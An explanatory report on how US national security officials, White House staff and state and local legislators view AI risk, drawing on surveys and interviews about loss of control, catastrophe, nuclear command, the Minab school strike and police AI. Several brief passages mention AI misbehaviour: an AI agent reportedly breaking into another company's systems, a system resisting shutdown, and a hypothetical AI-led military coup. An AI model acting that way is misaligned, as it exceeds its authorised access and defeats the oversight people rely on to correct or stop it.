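# What policymakers think about AI risk in national security and in civil government

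## Two kinds of AI risk and two kinds of government use

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a broad name for computer systems that predict, classify, recommend or write, usually after learning patterns from large amounts of data. Governments both regulate and use these systems. Police forces search photograph databases for a suspect's face, benefit offices score claims for likely fraud, and armed forces sort satellite images and pick out possible targets.

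Officials who say they worry about AI can mean different things. One may fear that a future system will escape human control, or that a foreign rival will build a better one first. Another may be thinking of a man arrested because software mistook his face for someone else's. The kind of risk is separate from the kind of government use, so either official could work in a defence ministry or a city hall. For example, a clerical error can lead an army to kill the wrong people, and a state can be threatened by a product that anyone can buy.

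### Kinds of risk

Catastrophic risk is the chance that AI contributes to mass death or to a lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, a threat to humanity as a whole. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), a directive on AI to the defence and intelligence agencies, defines the opposite condition, "controllability", as the ability to monitor what a system does and to "take corrective action as needed". Debates about loss of control mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Definitions of AGI vary, so two officials who both expect it soon may expect different things.

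National security risk is a danger that AI poses to a state, such as a cyberattack, help for an enemy's weapons programme, or a rival's lead in the technology. It overlaps with catastrophic risk, and people often mention the two together, but they can call for opposite policies. A rival's lead could take away a country's military advantage without killing anyone, which gives officials a reason to build faster. Losing control of AI is a catastrophic risk that would endanger the rival too, so it is a reason to slow down. The White House tries to address both concerns in NSPM-11, which orders agencies to adopt AI faster to keep a lead over adversaries and requires the systems they adopt to be reliable and controllable.

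Deployment harm is injury to people from an AI system in use, such as a wrongful arrest, a denied benefit or a mistaken strike. Discussions of it often refer to bias and due process. Bias is a systematic difference in how a system treats or misjudges groups of people. Due process is the right to notice, reasons and a fair chance to contest a government decision about oneself. Either problem can occur without the other. A scoring tool that errs equally often for every group still denies due process if nobody will tell a defendant how it reached the score, and people judged by a biased tool may have a full right of appeal.

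Other writers use different labels, most of them less exact. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object to calling bias and discrimination "near-term" issues and loss of control a "long-term" one. They point out that bias will persist for the foreseeable future and that failures of control may do serious damage within a decade. They also find "safety" misleading when it refers only to human extinction, since a biased police tool is a safety issue for the people it affects. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) uses "safety" for everything from immediate failures to existential danger. "AI security" can also be misread, because in NSPM-11 it means protecting an AI system from tampering, theft or failure, not protecting a country from AI.

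Much of this vocabulary comes from a dispute among researchers. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), the AI safety community has emphasized technical guarantees and long-term existential risk, while the AI ethics community has prioritized fairness, accountability and immediate social effects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, argue that this divide increasingly shapes which risks governments prioritize and which they sideline. Even if it does, officials need not divide as researchers do, and Bristow and colleagues consider the two camps a caricature even of researchers. People in both camps distrust companies to regulate themselves and support many of the same policies. Bristow and colleagues trace much of their remaining disagreement to a factual question about how likely AI agents are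 to get out of control, and to a difference in values between protecting the greatest number of people, including future generations, and helping those who are worst off now.

### Kinds of government use

National security use is government use of AI for defence, intelligence or military operations. Civil use is all other government use, including policing, courts, benefits and health.

American law draws a similar line, though it classifies computer systems rather than departments. The statutory definition, which the standards agency NIST reproduces in its glossary entry *national security system*, covers systems that involve intelligence activities, code-making and code-breaking for national security, command of military forces, or equipment that is part of a weapon. It also covers systems critical to military or intelligence missions, and systems that hold information classified for defence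 or foreign policy reasons. Routine payroll, finance, logistics and personnel software does not count as mission-critical. The Pentagon therefore runs both kinds of system. So does the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), which investigates ordinary crimes and whose director is one of the officials the president addressed NSPM-11 to.

The main federal rules for civil use of AI do not apply to AI inside a national security system. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued these rules, and the text is in AGORA's *Memo 25-21* (2025), part of an online archive of AI policy. The rules are strictest for "high-impact AI", the federal label for civil uses whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on rights or safety.

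That definition depends heavily on the words "principal basis", which *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) explains for agencies that recruit staff. Kupor, who directs the federal personnel office, tells agencies to ask what actually justifies a decision. If software summarises a job application and an official then reads the documents and bases the decision on them, the software's output is generally not a principal basis. It becomes one if the official approves the software's conclusion without checking the record.

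### The two distinctions together

Crossing the kind of risk with the kind of use gives four combinations.

| | National security use | Civil use |
|---|---|---|
| **Catastrophic or national security risk** | AI in nuclear command gives leaders a false picture of an attack | A commercial model, on sale to the public and to civil agencies, helps an attacker build a weapon or break into a power grid |
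| **Deployment harm** | An AI-assisted strike hits a school | A biased pretrial score keeps a defendant in jail |

In nuclear command, a catastrophe could begin with fairly ordinary software. Early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible missile launches, and human operators interpret the results. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes how AI could make this work more accurate. Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing software in 2024 that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks, and other tools could recognise when a faulty sensor has caused an alarm. The trouble comes in judging whether a launch is an attack, which is harder than detecting it and depends on political and military context that the software may lack.

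The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds three technical hazards: automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily; hallucinations, or false outputs that look sound; and software flaws that an enemy could exploit. These hazards do not require AGI. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, argue that current systems could help start a nuclear war by amplifying the blind spots of human decision-makers, speeding up escalation and overloading leaders with information during a crisis. In its annual defence act for 2025 (AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*), Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "requiring positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision on nuclear weapons.

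The mistaken strike happened on 28 February 2026, during the US-Israeli war against Iran, and hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. By Agahi's account, it killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), summarises American press reports on the causes. US intelligence had listed the site as military years earlier. Commercial satellite pictures from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, and American analysts noticed the change in 2019, but they recorded it in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Palantir's battlefield intelligence platform, the Maven Smart System, to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding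 flaws in intelligence.

How much AI is to blame is therefore in dispute, and this account comes from unnamed officials. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March but had not released the results when The Jerusalem Post published *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Still, the reported failures are familiar from civil life: a record was old, a warning was in the wrong database, and people assumed the software would catch the mistake.

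The commercial model fits the table least well. It belongs in the civil column because companies and the public use it, as well as government offices. Its danger comes from what it can do for anyone who has access to it, so a civil agency that uses it to draft letters adds little to the risk. Governments may still treat it as a security matter. FEDagent's *President Trump Orders National Security Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption* describes a June 2026 order that asked companies to submit advanced models to the federal government up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, reads that order, together with NSPM-11, as a sign that the administration has become more cautious after at first leaving AI companies fairly free to act as they chose.

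A pretrial risk score estimates how likely a defendant is to miss court or be arrested again before trial. If it overstates the risk for one group, more people from that group wait in jail.

"National security risk" and "risk from national security use" are different things. A national security risk is a danger to the state. Its source may be a foreign army, a criminal, or a supplier. NSPM-11, for example, requires agencies to make sure that no company can switch off or secretly alter an AI system on which the armed forces depend. Risk from national security use comes from using AI for national security, and it may endanger foreign schoolchildren or a country's own citizens under surveillance. Nuclear command involves both kinds of risk. A rival's lead in AI is a national security risk that doesn't arise from American use of AI, and the Minab strike was first of all a deployment harm, whatever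 damage it later did to American interests. An official who says "I work on AI and national security" could mean either kind of risk or both.

### Who the policymakers are

A policymaker is anyone who makes or directly shapes public rules: elected members, their senior staff, appointed officials, and senior civil servants or officers. They differ a good deal in their responsibilities and in what they see of AI at work.

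Legislators pass laws, approve budgets and question officials in hearings. The US Congress divides the subject among committees, so a member of an armed services committee hears mostly about weapons and rivals, while a member of a judiciary committee hears about courts and civil rights. Aides draft the bills and the questions, and they decide much of what members see.

Defence and intelligence officials buy, test and use AI, and watch what other countries do with it. NSPM-11 assigns both jobs to them. The head of the Pentagon must update its directive on autonomous weapons, the director of national intelligence must prioritise studying foreign AI, and commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties when they use AI. Civil agencies pay benefits, run health programmes, hire staff and regulate industries. Each federal agency covered by OMB's rules has a chief AI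 officer, who promotes the use of AI and tracks high-impact cases.

States, counties and cities run most policing and most criminal courts in the United States. Governors, state legislators and local councils set the budgets and many of the rules. Police leaders decide whether to buy a face-matching system and what officers must check before arresting someone based on a match. Judges decide on bail and sentences, sometimes after seeing a risk score, and rule on whether a defendant may challenge that score. Judges and police chiefs act as policymakers when their decisions bind others, as court rules, precedents and departmental orders do.

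Britain concentrates more of this power in ministers and their civil servants, although chief constables run their own forces. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws and the Parliament and member governments adopt them, but each member state remains responsible for its own national security. The two kinds of use therefore fall partly under different levels of government.

### Concern, attention and action

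An official's concern about a problem depends on at least two judgments, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked about the two separately for 18 scenarios, which they sorted into economic, ethical, misuse, accident, geopolitical, environmental and existential risks. This is useful because a single question about worry can hide a disagreement. Two officials may both call themselves "very concerned" about AI, one because discrimination seems almost certain and the other because extinction, though improbable, would be irreversible. Gruetzemacher and colleagues suggest that people need to look at causes when they disagree about likelihood, and at the chain of effects when they disagree about impact.

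Attention is the time, speech, staff and rule-making that officials give to a problem, and it can be more or less than their concern about the problem would suggest. An intelligence officer may think biased bail decisions are a disgrace but never have reason to work on them. A state legislator may spend months on a bill about faked videos because a constituent complained, while privately thinking AGI is the greater danger. So a difference between a general's priorities and a judge's may reflect their jobs more than their beliefs.

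Action is a decision that changes what people may or must do, or how much money they have to do it, such as a statute, a budget, a binding rule or an order to stop using a system. Drafting a rule, even for months, counts as attention until the rule is finished. Many problems get a good deal of attention but little action, because action also requires votes, legal authority and usually someone else's consent.

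Each kind of evidence covers a different part of what policymakers think and do about AI risk. Surveys record the concern officials report, and the answers depend on who responds and how the question describes the risk. Experiments that give different texts to randomly chosen groups can test whether a message changes people's concern or the priority they give to a problem. Public statements reflect what politicians are paying attention to, but also what they expect voters or colleagues to like. Laws and new bodies are actions, and they reflect what a majority could agree on more than what any one member fears. An agency's internal rules show which harms its leaders expect from their own systems and what they have promised to do about them, but not whether the staff comply. Case reports, such as court judgments and press investigations, document harms that happened and what officials did next,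 but they are a poor guide to how common such harms are.

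## What national security officials say in surveys and interviews

In September 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, published *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 111 people who work or have worked on US national security. It reports their answers to more than 70 questions on AI's progress, warfare, weapons of mass destruction and policy. Respondents worried a good deal about hostile use of AI, and many thought people could lose control of it. The published results contain far less on bias and due process. Interviews with three people who worked in the White House between 2021 and 2025 add a little on these two subjects.

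### Who answered

IST developed the questionnaire between January and March 2026 with help from the Forecasting Research Institute, where two of the four authors work. It collected answers from 30 April to 15 July. Staff sent 350 invitations through their professional networks, asked participants to suggest other people, and offered $150 for a completed survey. Of the 111 people who finished, 16 answered in an interview and the rest answered online. Everyone answered the general questions, and people with relevant expertise could also answer optional sections on cybersecurity (42 respondents), nuclear weapons (42), and chemical and biological weapons (25).

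Most respondents (87%) were serving or had served in the US government, for a median of ten years. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and former senior directors of the National Security Council staff. The rest were academics, technologists and private-sector experts. Among those with government experience, 47% had worked in the Defence Department, 36% in the State Department, 33% in the Executive Office of the President, 21% in the intelligence agencies, 17% in Congress or its support agencies and 6% in the FBI. Many had worked in several places, so these figures add up to more than 100%.

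About 85% of respondents dealt with AI risks and opportunities in their jobs, and 55% named technology or technology policy as an area of expertise, compared with 35% who named defence and weapons. Officials who work less on AI, such as battalion commanders or embassy staff, might answer quite differently.

### AGI, loss of control and catastrophe

IST described AGI as AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents gave the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of AGI arriving. The median year for a 50% chance was 2032, and 80% of respondents gave a year no later than 2035. The median date for the move from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that significantly surpasses people in all domains, was 2038. Twenty respondents said that move would never happen.

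Seventeen respondents gave inconsistent dates, such as an earlier year for a 90% chance than for a 50% chance. The researchers kept each of these respondents' middle estimate and dropped the other two. Some respondents were evidently not used to expressing their beliefs as probabilities, which is a reason to give little weight to small differences in the answers.

The median respondent gave a 33% chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. The middle half of answers ranged from 15% to 75%, and 87% of respondents gave a figure of 10% or more.

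Part of this spread may come from the wording of the question, since "outside human control" could describe either a system that resists attempts to shut it down or a government that has handed so much work to software that nobody can check it all. Several respondents wrote about a slow erosion of oversight, and 39% put people "gradually ceding agency" to AI among their top three threats to national security.

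The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) exaggerated the result in its publicity. Respondents' median estimate of the probability of loss of control was 33%, so at least half of them thought it would probably not happen. IST's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), instead reports that 33% of respondents "expected" it. According to *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026), Tkeshelashvili said at the launch event that respondents were "very confident" that it would happen within ten years.

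Respondents considered a catastrophe much less likely than a loss of control. IST defined a catastrophe as an AI-caused event that kills more than 10 million people before 2050. Of the respondents, 26% put the chance at 10% or more, and 40% at 5% or more. A majority thought the chance of human extinction from AI within 50 years was below 1%. Many respondents therefore probably had in mind a loss of control that would fall well short of catastrophe.

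IST also asked how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. The largest group, 35%, set the limit below 1%, while 26% set it at 5% or higher, including 12% who set it at 20% or higher. Another 24% felt too uncertain to name a number.

The survey's most quoted result is that 61% of respondents think the risk of catastrophe has reached or passed their own limit. This result compares each person's limit with their estimate of the risk, and only 56 of the 111 respondents gave concrete answers to both questions. Of these 56, 25 (45%) put the risk in a higher range than their limit, 9 (16%) in the same range and 22 (39%) in a lower one. The 61% includes the nine in the same range, although their estimates could have been slightly below their limits. So only 25 of the 111 respondents clearly thought the risk was too high by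 their own standard. The result also depends as much on how low people set their limits as on how high they estimate the risk. For example, somebody who would tolerate a risk of less than 1% passes that limit with an estimate of 2%.

### Nuclear weapons and international norms

Respondents agreed much more about nuclear weapons. IST gave them a list of possible "red lines", meaning uses of AI to rule out in advance, and they chose the ones they would propose.

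| Proposed red line | Share of respondents in favour |
|---|---|
| Humans, not AI, make any decision to use nuclear weapons | 96% |
| No autonomous AI control of nuclear command, control and communications | 89% |
| No autonomous military action that could cause escalation between states | 70% |
| No autonomous cyber operations | 67% |
| No autonomous escalation of military operations | 65% |
| No lethal action by autonomous systems without human authorisation | 56% |
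| No AI in mass surveillance | 52% |

American policy already reserves nuclear decisions for people, which makes the agreement on them less striking. Fewer respondents supported limits on conventional weapons. Only 56% would rule out lethal action without human authorisation, even though respondents ranked weapons that could act this way second among their concerns about military AI. Their top concern was that AI would make operations too fast for commanders to control.

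Specialists were wary of giving AI even a supporting role in nuclear command. Of the 42 people who answered the nuclear section, half thought the risks of integrating current or near-term AI outweighed the benefits, and 21% took a positive view. When ranking the dangers, 62% put erroneous or ambiguous AI recommendations in their top three, and the same share included automation bias under time pressure. In written answers, they feared accidental war more than deliberate attack. Several trusted older software whose reasoning an operator can trace, but did not trust generative models, because a crisis would leave no time to check their output.

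Respondents also rated a list of diplomatic and geopolitical risks from 1 ("not concerned") to 5 ("extremely concerned"). More than a third gave a 5 to the lack of international norms for military AI. Nobody gave a 5 to any other risk, which is odd for a group this size and may partly reflect how IST laid out the question. Other answers suggest that the concern about norms is real, though. Most respondents wanted the United States to pursue arms control agreements on AI-enabled weapons, and only 10% were opposed. But respondents rated international coordination the least effective of the listed measures against catastrophic risk, behind testing and technical safeguards.

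### Technical expertise

Asked an open question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, many respondents named a shortage of technical knowledge inside government. Their complaints included a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and a policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". They linked this to dependence on AI companies, since an agency without its own experts and tests has to take a seller's word for what a product can do. Some thought companies could exploit the gap to shape policy for profit.

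IST doesn't say how many people made these complaints, and people asked about gaps are likely to complain. Respondents also disagreed about which mistakes officials make: some thought officials overestimate current systems, while others thought they underestimate the speed of progress ("We are fighting the war of 2023 still"). One complained that leaders' focus on risk was holding back innovation. So it is hard to say whether better technical knowledge would make officials more or less worried about AI.

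Most respondents (87%) thought AI could infer sensitive information from open-source data, but only 6% ranked this among the top three threats. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that officials may lack the expertise to recognize the risk. A simpler explanation is that respondents could pick only three threats and considered others worse.

### Bias, civil liberties and civilian harm

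None of the survey's 58 numbered findings is about bias against groups, due process or civilian deaths. IST's report does not include the questionnaire, so these subjects may still have been among the options.

A ban on AI in mass surveillance, the red line most relevant to civil liberties, had the least support, at 52%. The other 48% don't necessarily approve of mass surveillance. IST presented the red lines as ways "to prevent escalation or large-scale harm", so a respondent could object to domestic spying on constitutional grounds and still not select the ban.

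Harm to civilians comes up mainly in the written answers. One respondent called for a ban on autonomous weapons directed at people, citing the use of small drones for "human safari" in Ukraine. Others warned that removing oversight by military lawyers and inspectors general could be "deeply catastrophic." IST reports no finding on mistaken targeting, although it was still revising its questions when a missile hit a school in Minab in February 2026.

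The survey's framing probably explains much of this. IST asked respondents to rank the top three threats from AI "to U.S. national security". Most (72%) included adversarial misuse, such as AI-enabled biological or cyber weapons, and 51% included automated disinformation. Vulnerabilities in AI systems and the gradual ceding of agency followed at 39% each. A wrongful arrest or a denied benefit is not a threat to national security, so even an official who cared deeply about biased policing would have had no good reason to mention it.

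### Weaknesses of the survey

IST's sample is small and not random. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that it probably over-represents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Most people IST invited did not complete the survey, and those with little interest in AI had the least reason to spend 30 to 50 minutes on it. The figures on catastrophe and loss of control may therefore overstate concern among national security officials. All respondents also saw the answer options in the same order, which can favour those near the top.

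Another possible source of bias is the Future of Life Institute, which funded the survey and was IST's partner in the wider project. It campaigns on AI risk, and in October 2025 published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The institute's head of AI and national security, Hamza Chaudhry, spoke at the launch and called the survey a "wake up call for policymakers". IST says its authors alone are responsible for the analysis.

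The results give only limited support to campaigners for AI safety, however. On the trade-off between speed and safety in AI development, 38% chose a balanced approach, 32% leaned towards safety and 29% towards speed. Only 12% wanted to prioritise safety strongly. The funder's influence is easier to suspect in the publicity and in the choice of questions, many of which were about AGI and catastrophe.

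The answers also depend on when IST collected them. It began soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a frontier model, and finished days before OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Tkeshelashvili expected that the incident would have influenced the answers if respondents had known about it. She also said that many respondents had revised their forecasts in the few months before they took part.

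The survey reveals little about military officers because IST does not report separate results for officers and civilians. It also does not separate serving officials from former ones, though Bridget Williams, one of the survey's authors, said at the launch that the sample included many people currently serving in government, a group her institute had found very hard to reach. Retired generals can speak more freely than serving generals, but they may know less about the systems now in use.

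### Accounts from inside the White House

Tantum Collins worked on technology strategy at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy in 2021 and 2022. He was about to return to the White House when he gave the interview *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, October 2023). Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, spoke on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution in August 2025, in the episode *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. Dean Ball spent five months in the Trump White House in 2025 as the main staff writer of its AI Action Plan, and described the experience on the podcast 80,000 Hours later that year.

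Each could speak only for the parts of government he had seen, and Collins stressed that he had seen only a "sliver". The interviewers also had their own interests. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed both Collins and Ball, told Collins he wanted to focus on extinction risk and worst-case scenarios.

**Misuse.** All three took the misuse of AI seriously, as did most of IST's respondents. Collins said the idea had caught on easily because security agencies had tracked chemical and biological weapons for decades and built up their monitoring of terrorist groups after the attacks of 2001, and because COVID-19 had made everyone more aware of pandemics. AI that could help someone make a pathogen was a new version of a problem the agencies already had staff for. Sullivan's list of security risks also began with cyber and biological threats from non-state actors, followed by the danger that a rival might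 gain a military advantage. Ball, who is sceptical of most AI regulation, called catastrophic misuse an obviously real threat and thought measures against biological and cyber risks could win support from both parties.

Their views differed more on loss of control. In 2023, Collins said, officials were likely to dismiss anyone who described AI risk in the language of science fiction. They responded better to familiar problems, such as a model that behaves in a racist way even though its developers tried to prevent it. He thought that many times more people worried about specific failures like this than would call alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) a serious general risk. On this account, an example of bias could help an official see why control is difficult.

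Sullivan sorts the risks and opportunities of AI into four categories: security, economics, society and existential questions. He concentrated on the first three because he found the existential ones "too imponderable at the moment". When his interviewer pressed him, he said that he took them seriously but felt less equipped to give answers about them than about cyberattacks or job losses. He also argued that solving the more immediate problems would prepare governments for the larger ones.

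Ball did think it unlikely that a model would turn against people of its own accord, though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80% or more. He also objected to the policies that would follow from treating this as the main threat, such as licences for large-scale computing and much more government surveillance. Yet he said that in some sense people "lost control of technology" thousands of years ago, since nobody directs its effects on society. Someone with his views could have answered IST's question about control with a very low or very high number, depending on what they took "control" to mean.

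Officials may well have become much more worried about loss of control between 2023 and 2026, but these interviews and the survey do not show that they did, because IST questioned different people and no earlier survey with the same questions is available.

Sullivan and Ball both worried that the armed forces would adopt AI too slowly. Late in his time in office, Sullivan helped issue a memorandum directing security agencies to move faster, but he still saw cultural and bureaucratic obstacles at the Pentagon. When Wiblin asked Ball about a future in which AI runs most of the military and stages a coup, Ball replied that the government's problem was "very much the opposite". He expected that connecting all the military's equipment through a common system would take 15 to 20 years, perhaps more. Many of IST's respondents had similar complaints, and about a quarter of the answers on what holds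 back military AI mentioned slow procurement. These officials see falling behind a rival as a national security risk that their own agencies can help reduce.

**Bias and rights.** Collins's account suggests that some people in the White House were concerned about discrimination, but mostly outside the national security staff. He was on the science office's national security team, while the office's science and society team produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of principles for protecting the public from harmful automated systems. He said the teams often worked together but had different priorities, and nobody clearly coordinated AI policy across the government. When Wiblin asked which outcomes short of extinction worried him most, Collins declined to rank them, but said he cared a lot about the risk that AI would increase the power of the state faster than citizens' ability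 to direct it. He feared that autocracies would gain on democracies as a result, though he did not expect the United States or Britain to become autocratic in the medium term.

Sullivan's examples of risks to society were misinformation and alienation. Ball criticized the Biden administration for lumping bias and misinformation together with bioweapons and the end of the world, which he said had turned many people against AI safety as a whole. He was especially hostile to disparate-impact analysis, which treats unequal outcomes between groups as evidence of discrimination, but he did not dismiss present-day harms in general. He urged people who worry about catastrophe to pay more attention to children's safety, citing the case of a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. He pointed out that neither the Biden administration's main AI documents nor his own Action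 Plan had mentioned children's safety.

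## What legislators, congressional aides and local officials say in surveys

IST's survey gave national security officials little opportunity to mention policing or benefits. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked American state legislators about police AI and autonomous weapons in a single questionnaire, so the same people judged a civil use and a military one. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed elected local officials in 2022 and again in 2023. Two regular polls of congressional aides are more recent, but their questions are mostly about who should regulate AI and whether Congress will act.

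| Respondents | When they answered | Number |
|---|---|---|
| State legislators or their staff | December 2021 to early 2022 | 129 |
| Local elected officials | Spring 2022 | 524 |
| Local elected officials | Spring 2023 | 504 |
| Senior congressional aides | November 2025 | 85 |
| Senior congressional aides | April 2026 | Not given |
| Congressional aides | Reported February 2026 | Not given |

The state legislators and the 2022 group of local officials replied before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The 2023 group could have tried ChatGPT and GPT-4, but AI has changed a great deal since then. Only the aides answered in the period of recent frontier models, and nobody asked them much about risk.

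### State legislators on police AI and autonomous weapons

Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states took part, a response rate of just under 2%. Staff could answer on a legislator's behalf. The six states with no replies included California and Texas, the two most populous. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of all state legislators.

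The questionnaire took three to five minutes. It opened with a definition of AI and examples such as identifying people from photographs, diagnosing skin cancer and blocking spam. Chatbots were not among the examples, and no questions covered human extinction or loss of control.

Respondents read short cases for and against each of five uses of AI, and chose one of four answers for each use. Those who thought the risks outweighed the benefits could answer either that people should discourage the technology or that it needs careful management or regulation. Jacobson and colleagues combined these two answers to get the percentages below.

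| Use of AI | Democrats who saw more risk than benefit | Republicans who saw more risk than benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% |
| Predicting crime for the police | 51% | 18% |
| Recommending products, news and posts | 53% | 48% |
| Automating work | 30% | 18% |
| Self-driving cars | 28% | 31% |

Legislators in both parties were warier of autonomous weapons than of police AI, by 14 percentage points among Democrats and 11 among Republicans. The sample has too many Republicans, so the raw totals slightly understate overall concern. If the two parties' answers are weighted by their actual numbers in state legislatures, about 45% of legislators saw more risk than benefit in autonomous weapons and about 33% in police AI.

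This is some evidence against the idea that officials worry most about the harms closest to their own work, since state legislators make many of the rules for policing but have no say over which weapons the armed forces buy. However, the difference between the two uses amounts to about six Democrats and nine Republicans, and Jacobson and colleagues do not report a test of whether it could be due to chance. Republicans were most worried about recommendation systems, which are neither a police tool nor a weapon.

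The wording may also have affected the answers. In the police question, respondents read that "civil rights groups and some researchers" say predictive systems increase arrests in minority neighbourhoods without reducing crime, while in the weapons question they read only that "some worry" about danger and a reckless arms race. A Republican who distrusts civil rights groups might have rejected the criticism of police AI because of who made it. The same researchers' case studies of state laws support this reading, since arguments about racial bias tended to divide the parties more than arguments about transparency.

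The police question also covered only software that predicts where crime will occur, so the answers are weak evidence of views on facial recognition or on risk scores in bail and sentencing. The 82% of Republicans who did not put the risks first may still have had concerns about the software, because one of their options was that the benefits were greater but the technology still needed careful management or regulation.

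Voters do not seem to divide in the same way. Jacobson and colleagues cite research by Kaylyn Schiff and colleagues (2025), which found that Democrats were more willing than other members of the public to support controversial police uses of AI, such as predictive policing, even though they trusted the police less. Legislators may be following party activists and interest groups more than their voters, but the surveys were several years apart and used different questions.

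### How certain is the party gap?

The 33-point gap between the parties on police AI comes from a small sample of about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Researchers commonly express the uncertainty in such an estimate with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated random samples.

The calculation starts with the standard error of the gap, which measures how much the gap would typically vary from one sample to another:

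standard error = √[0.51 × 0.49 / 43 + 0.18 × 0.82 / 84] ≈ 0.087

The two fractions are the uncertainty in the Democrats' 51% and the Republicans' 18%, respectively. Multiplying 0.087 by 1.96 gives a margin of about 17 points on either side of the estimate, so the interval runs from roughly 16 to 50 points. The same method gives 19 to 53 points for autonomous weapons, so the survey cannot show which of the two uses divides the parties more.

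The real intervals may be wider, because not everyone answered every question. In one analysis, Jacobson and colleagues could use only the 91 legislators who answered all 12 questions it required. If a similar number answered the police question, about 30 Democrats and 59 Republicans, its interval would be 13 to 53 points.

The formula assumes that the respondents are a random sample, but about 99% of Democratic legislators and 98% of Republican ones did not reply to the emailed survey. Suppose 35% of all Democratic legislators thought the risks of police AI outweighed the benefits, and they were twice as likely as other Democrats to reply. They would then make up about 52% of the Democrats in the survey, close to the 51% that Jacobson and colleagues found.

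The sample resembles the full population of state legislators in sex, length of service and the split between upper and lower chambers. This is mildly reassuring, but respondents may not have been typical in their interest in AI. Democratic legislators were probably more worried than Republican ones about police AI in early 2022, though the size of the difference is much less certain.

### Agreement on risk, disagreement on regulation

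Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to more general questions. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% of legislators (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) picked the one that called AI's social and ethical risks "a major concern". Almost all legislators (96%) wanted AI to be managed carefully, and 65% thought it was better to start regulating immediately than to wait.

These figures probably overstate how deeply the respondents agreed. "Careful management" is hard to object to and could mean anything from a voluntary code to a ban. The alternative to calling the risks a major concern was to say that the benefits were "tremendous" and the risks would not be too difficult to address, which a moderately worried person could hardly choose. "Social and ethical risks" is also broad. A Democrat might have been thinking of biased arrests, and a Republican of how social media companies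 use people's data.

The parties disagreed more about what governments should do:

| Preferred approach | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Formal regulation | 67% | 38% |
| Monitoring, oversight and incentives, without formal regulation | 33% | 53% |
| Companies regulate themselves, with little oversight | 0% | 8% |

Even so, only 8% of Republicans in the states wanted to leave companies largely to themselves. Support for building up the government's own AI staff and expertise was about 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats, though national security officials often complained about a shortage of such expertise.

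Respondents agreed more on some specific proposals. Privacy legislation had the most support, at 64%, with 70% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans in favour. A requirement for companies to assess the risks of certain AI products came second, at 45%, with no significant difference between the parties. Respondents could select as many proposals as they liked, so the 55% who did not select risk assessments may have had no strong view on them.

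Legislators also ranked seven groups by how important it is to listen to them on AI. On average, Republicans placed private companies much higher than Democrats did. Both parties ranked academics and think tanks second for advice on ethical and social questions and third on security and economic competitiveness. So legislators in both parties may be willing to listen to researchers, at least on particular problems.

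A further analysis by Jacobson and colleagues suggests that party was not the main source of disagreement. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few underlying patterns in answers to many questions. The main pattern, which accounted for 54% of the variation, contrasted support for innovation with support for ethics, regulation and careful management, and was only weakly related to party. The second pattern, which accounted for 21%, was more closely related to party. The analysis left out the questions on police AI and weapons, where party differences were large.

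The survey asked legislators whether it was more pressing to keep the United States the global leader in AI or to make sure that AI respects human rights and ethical values, which is close to asking whether they cared more about national security or about rights. The article does not give the percentages for this question, or for another on how high a priority AI should be compared with subjects such as health and education. The survey is therefore better evidence of how concerned legislators are about AI than of how much attention they give it.

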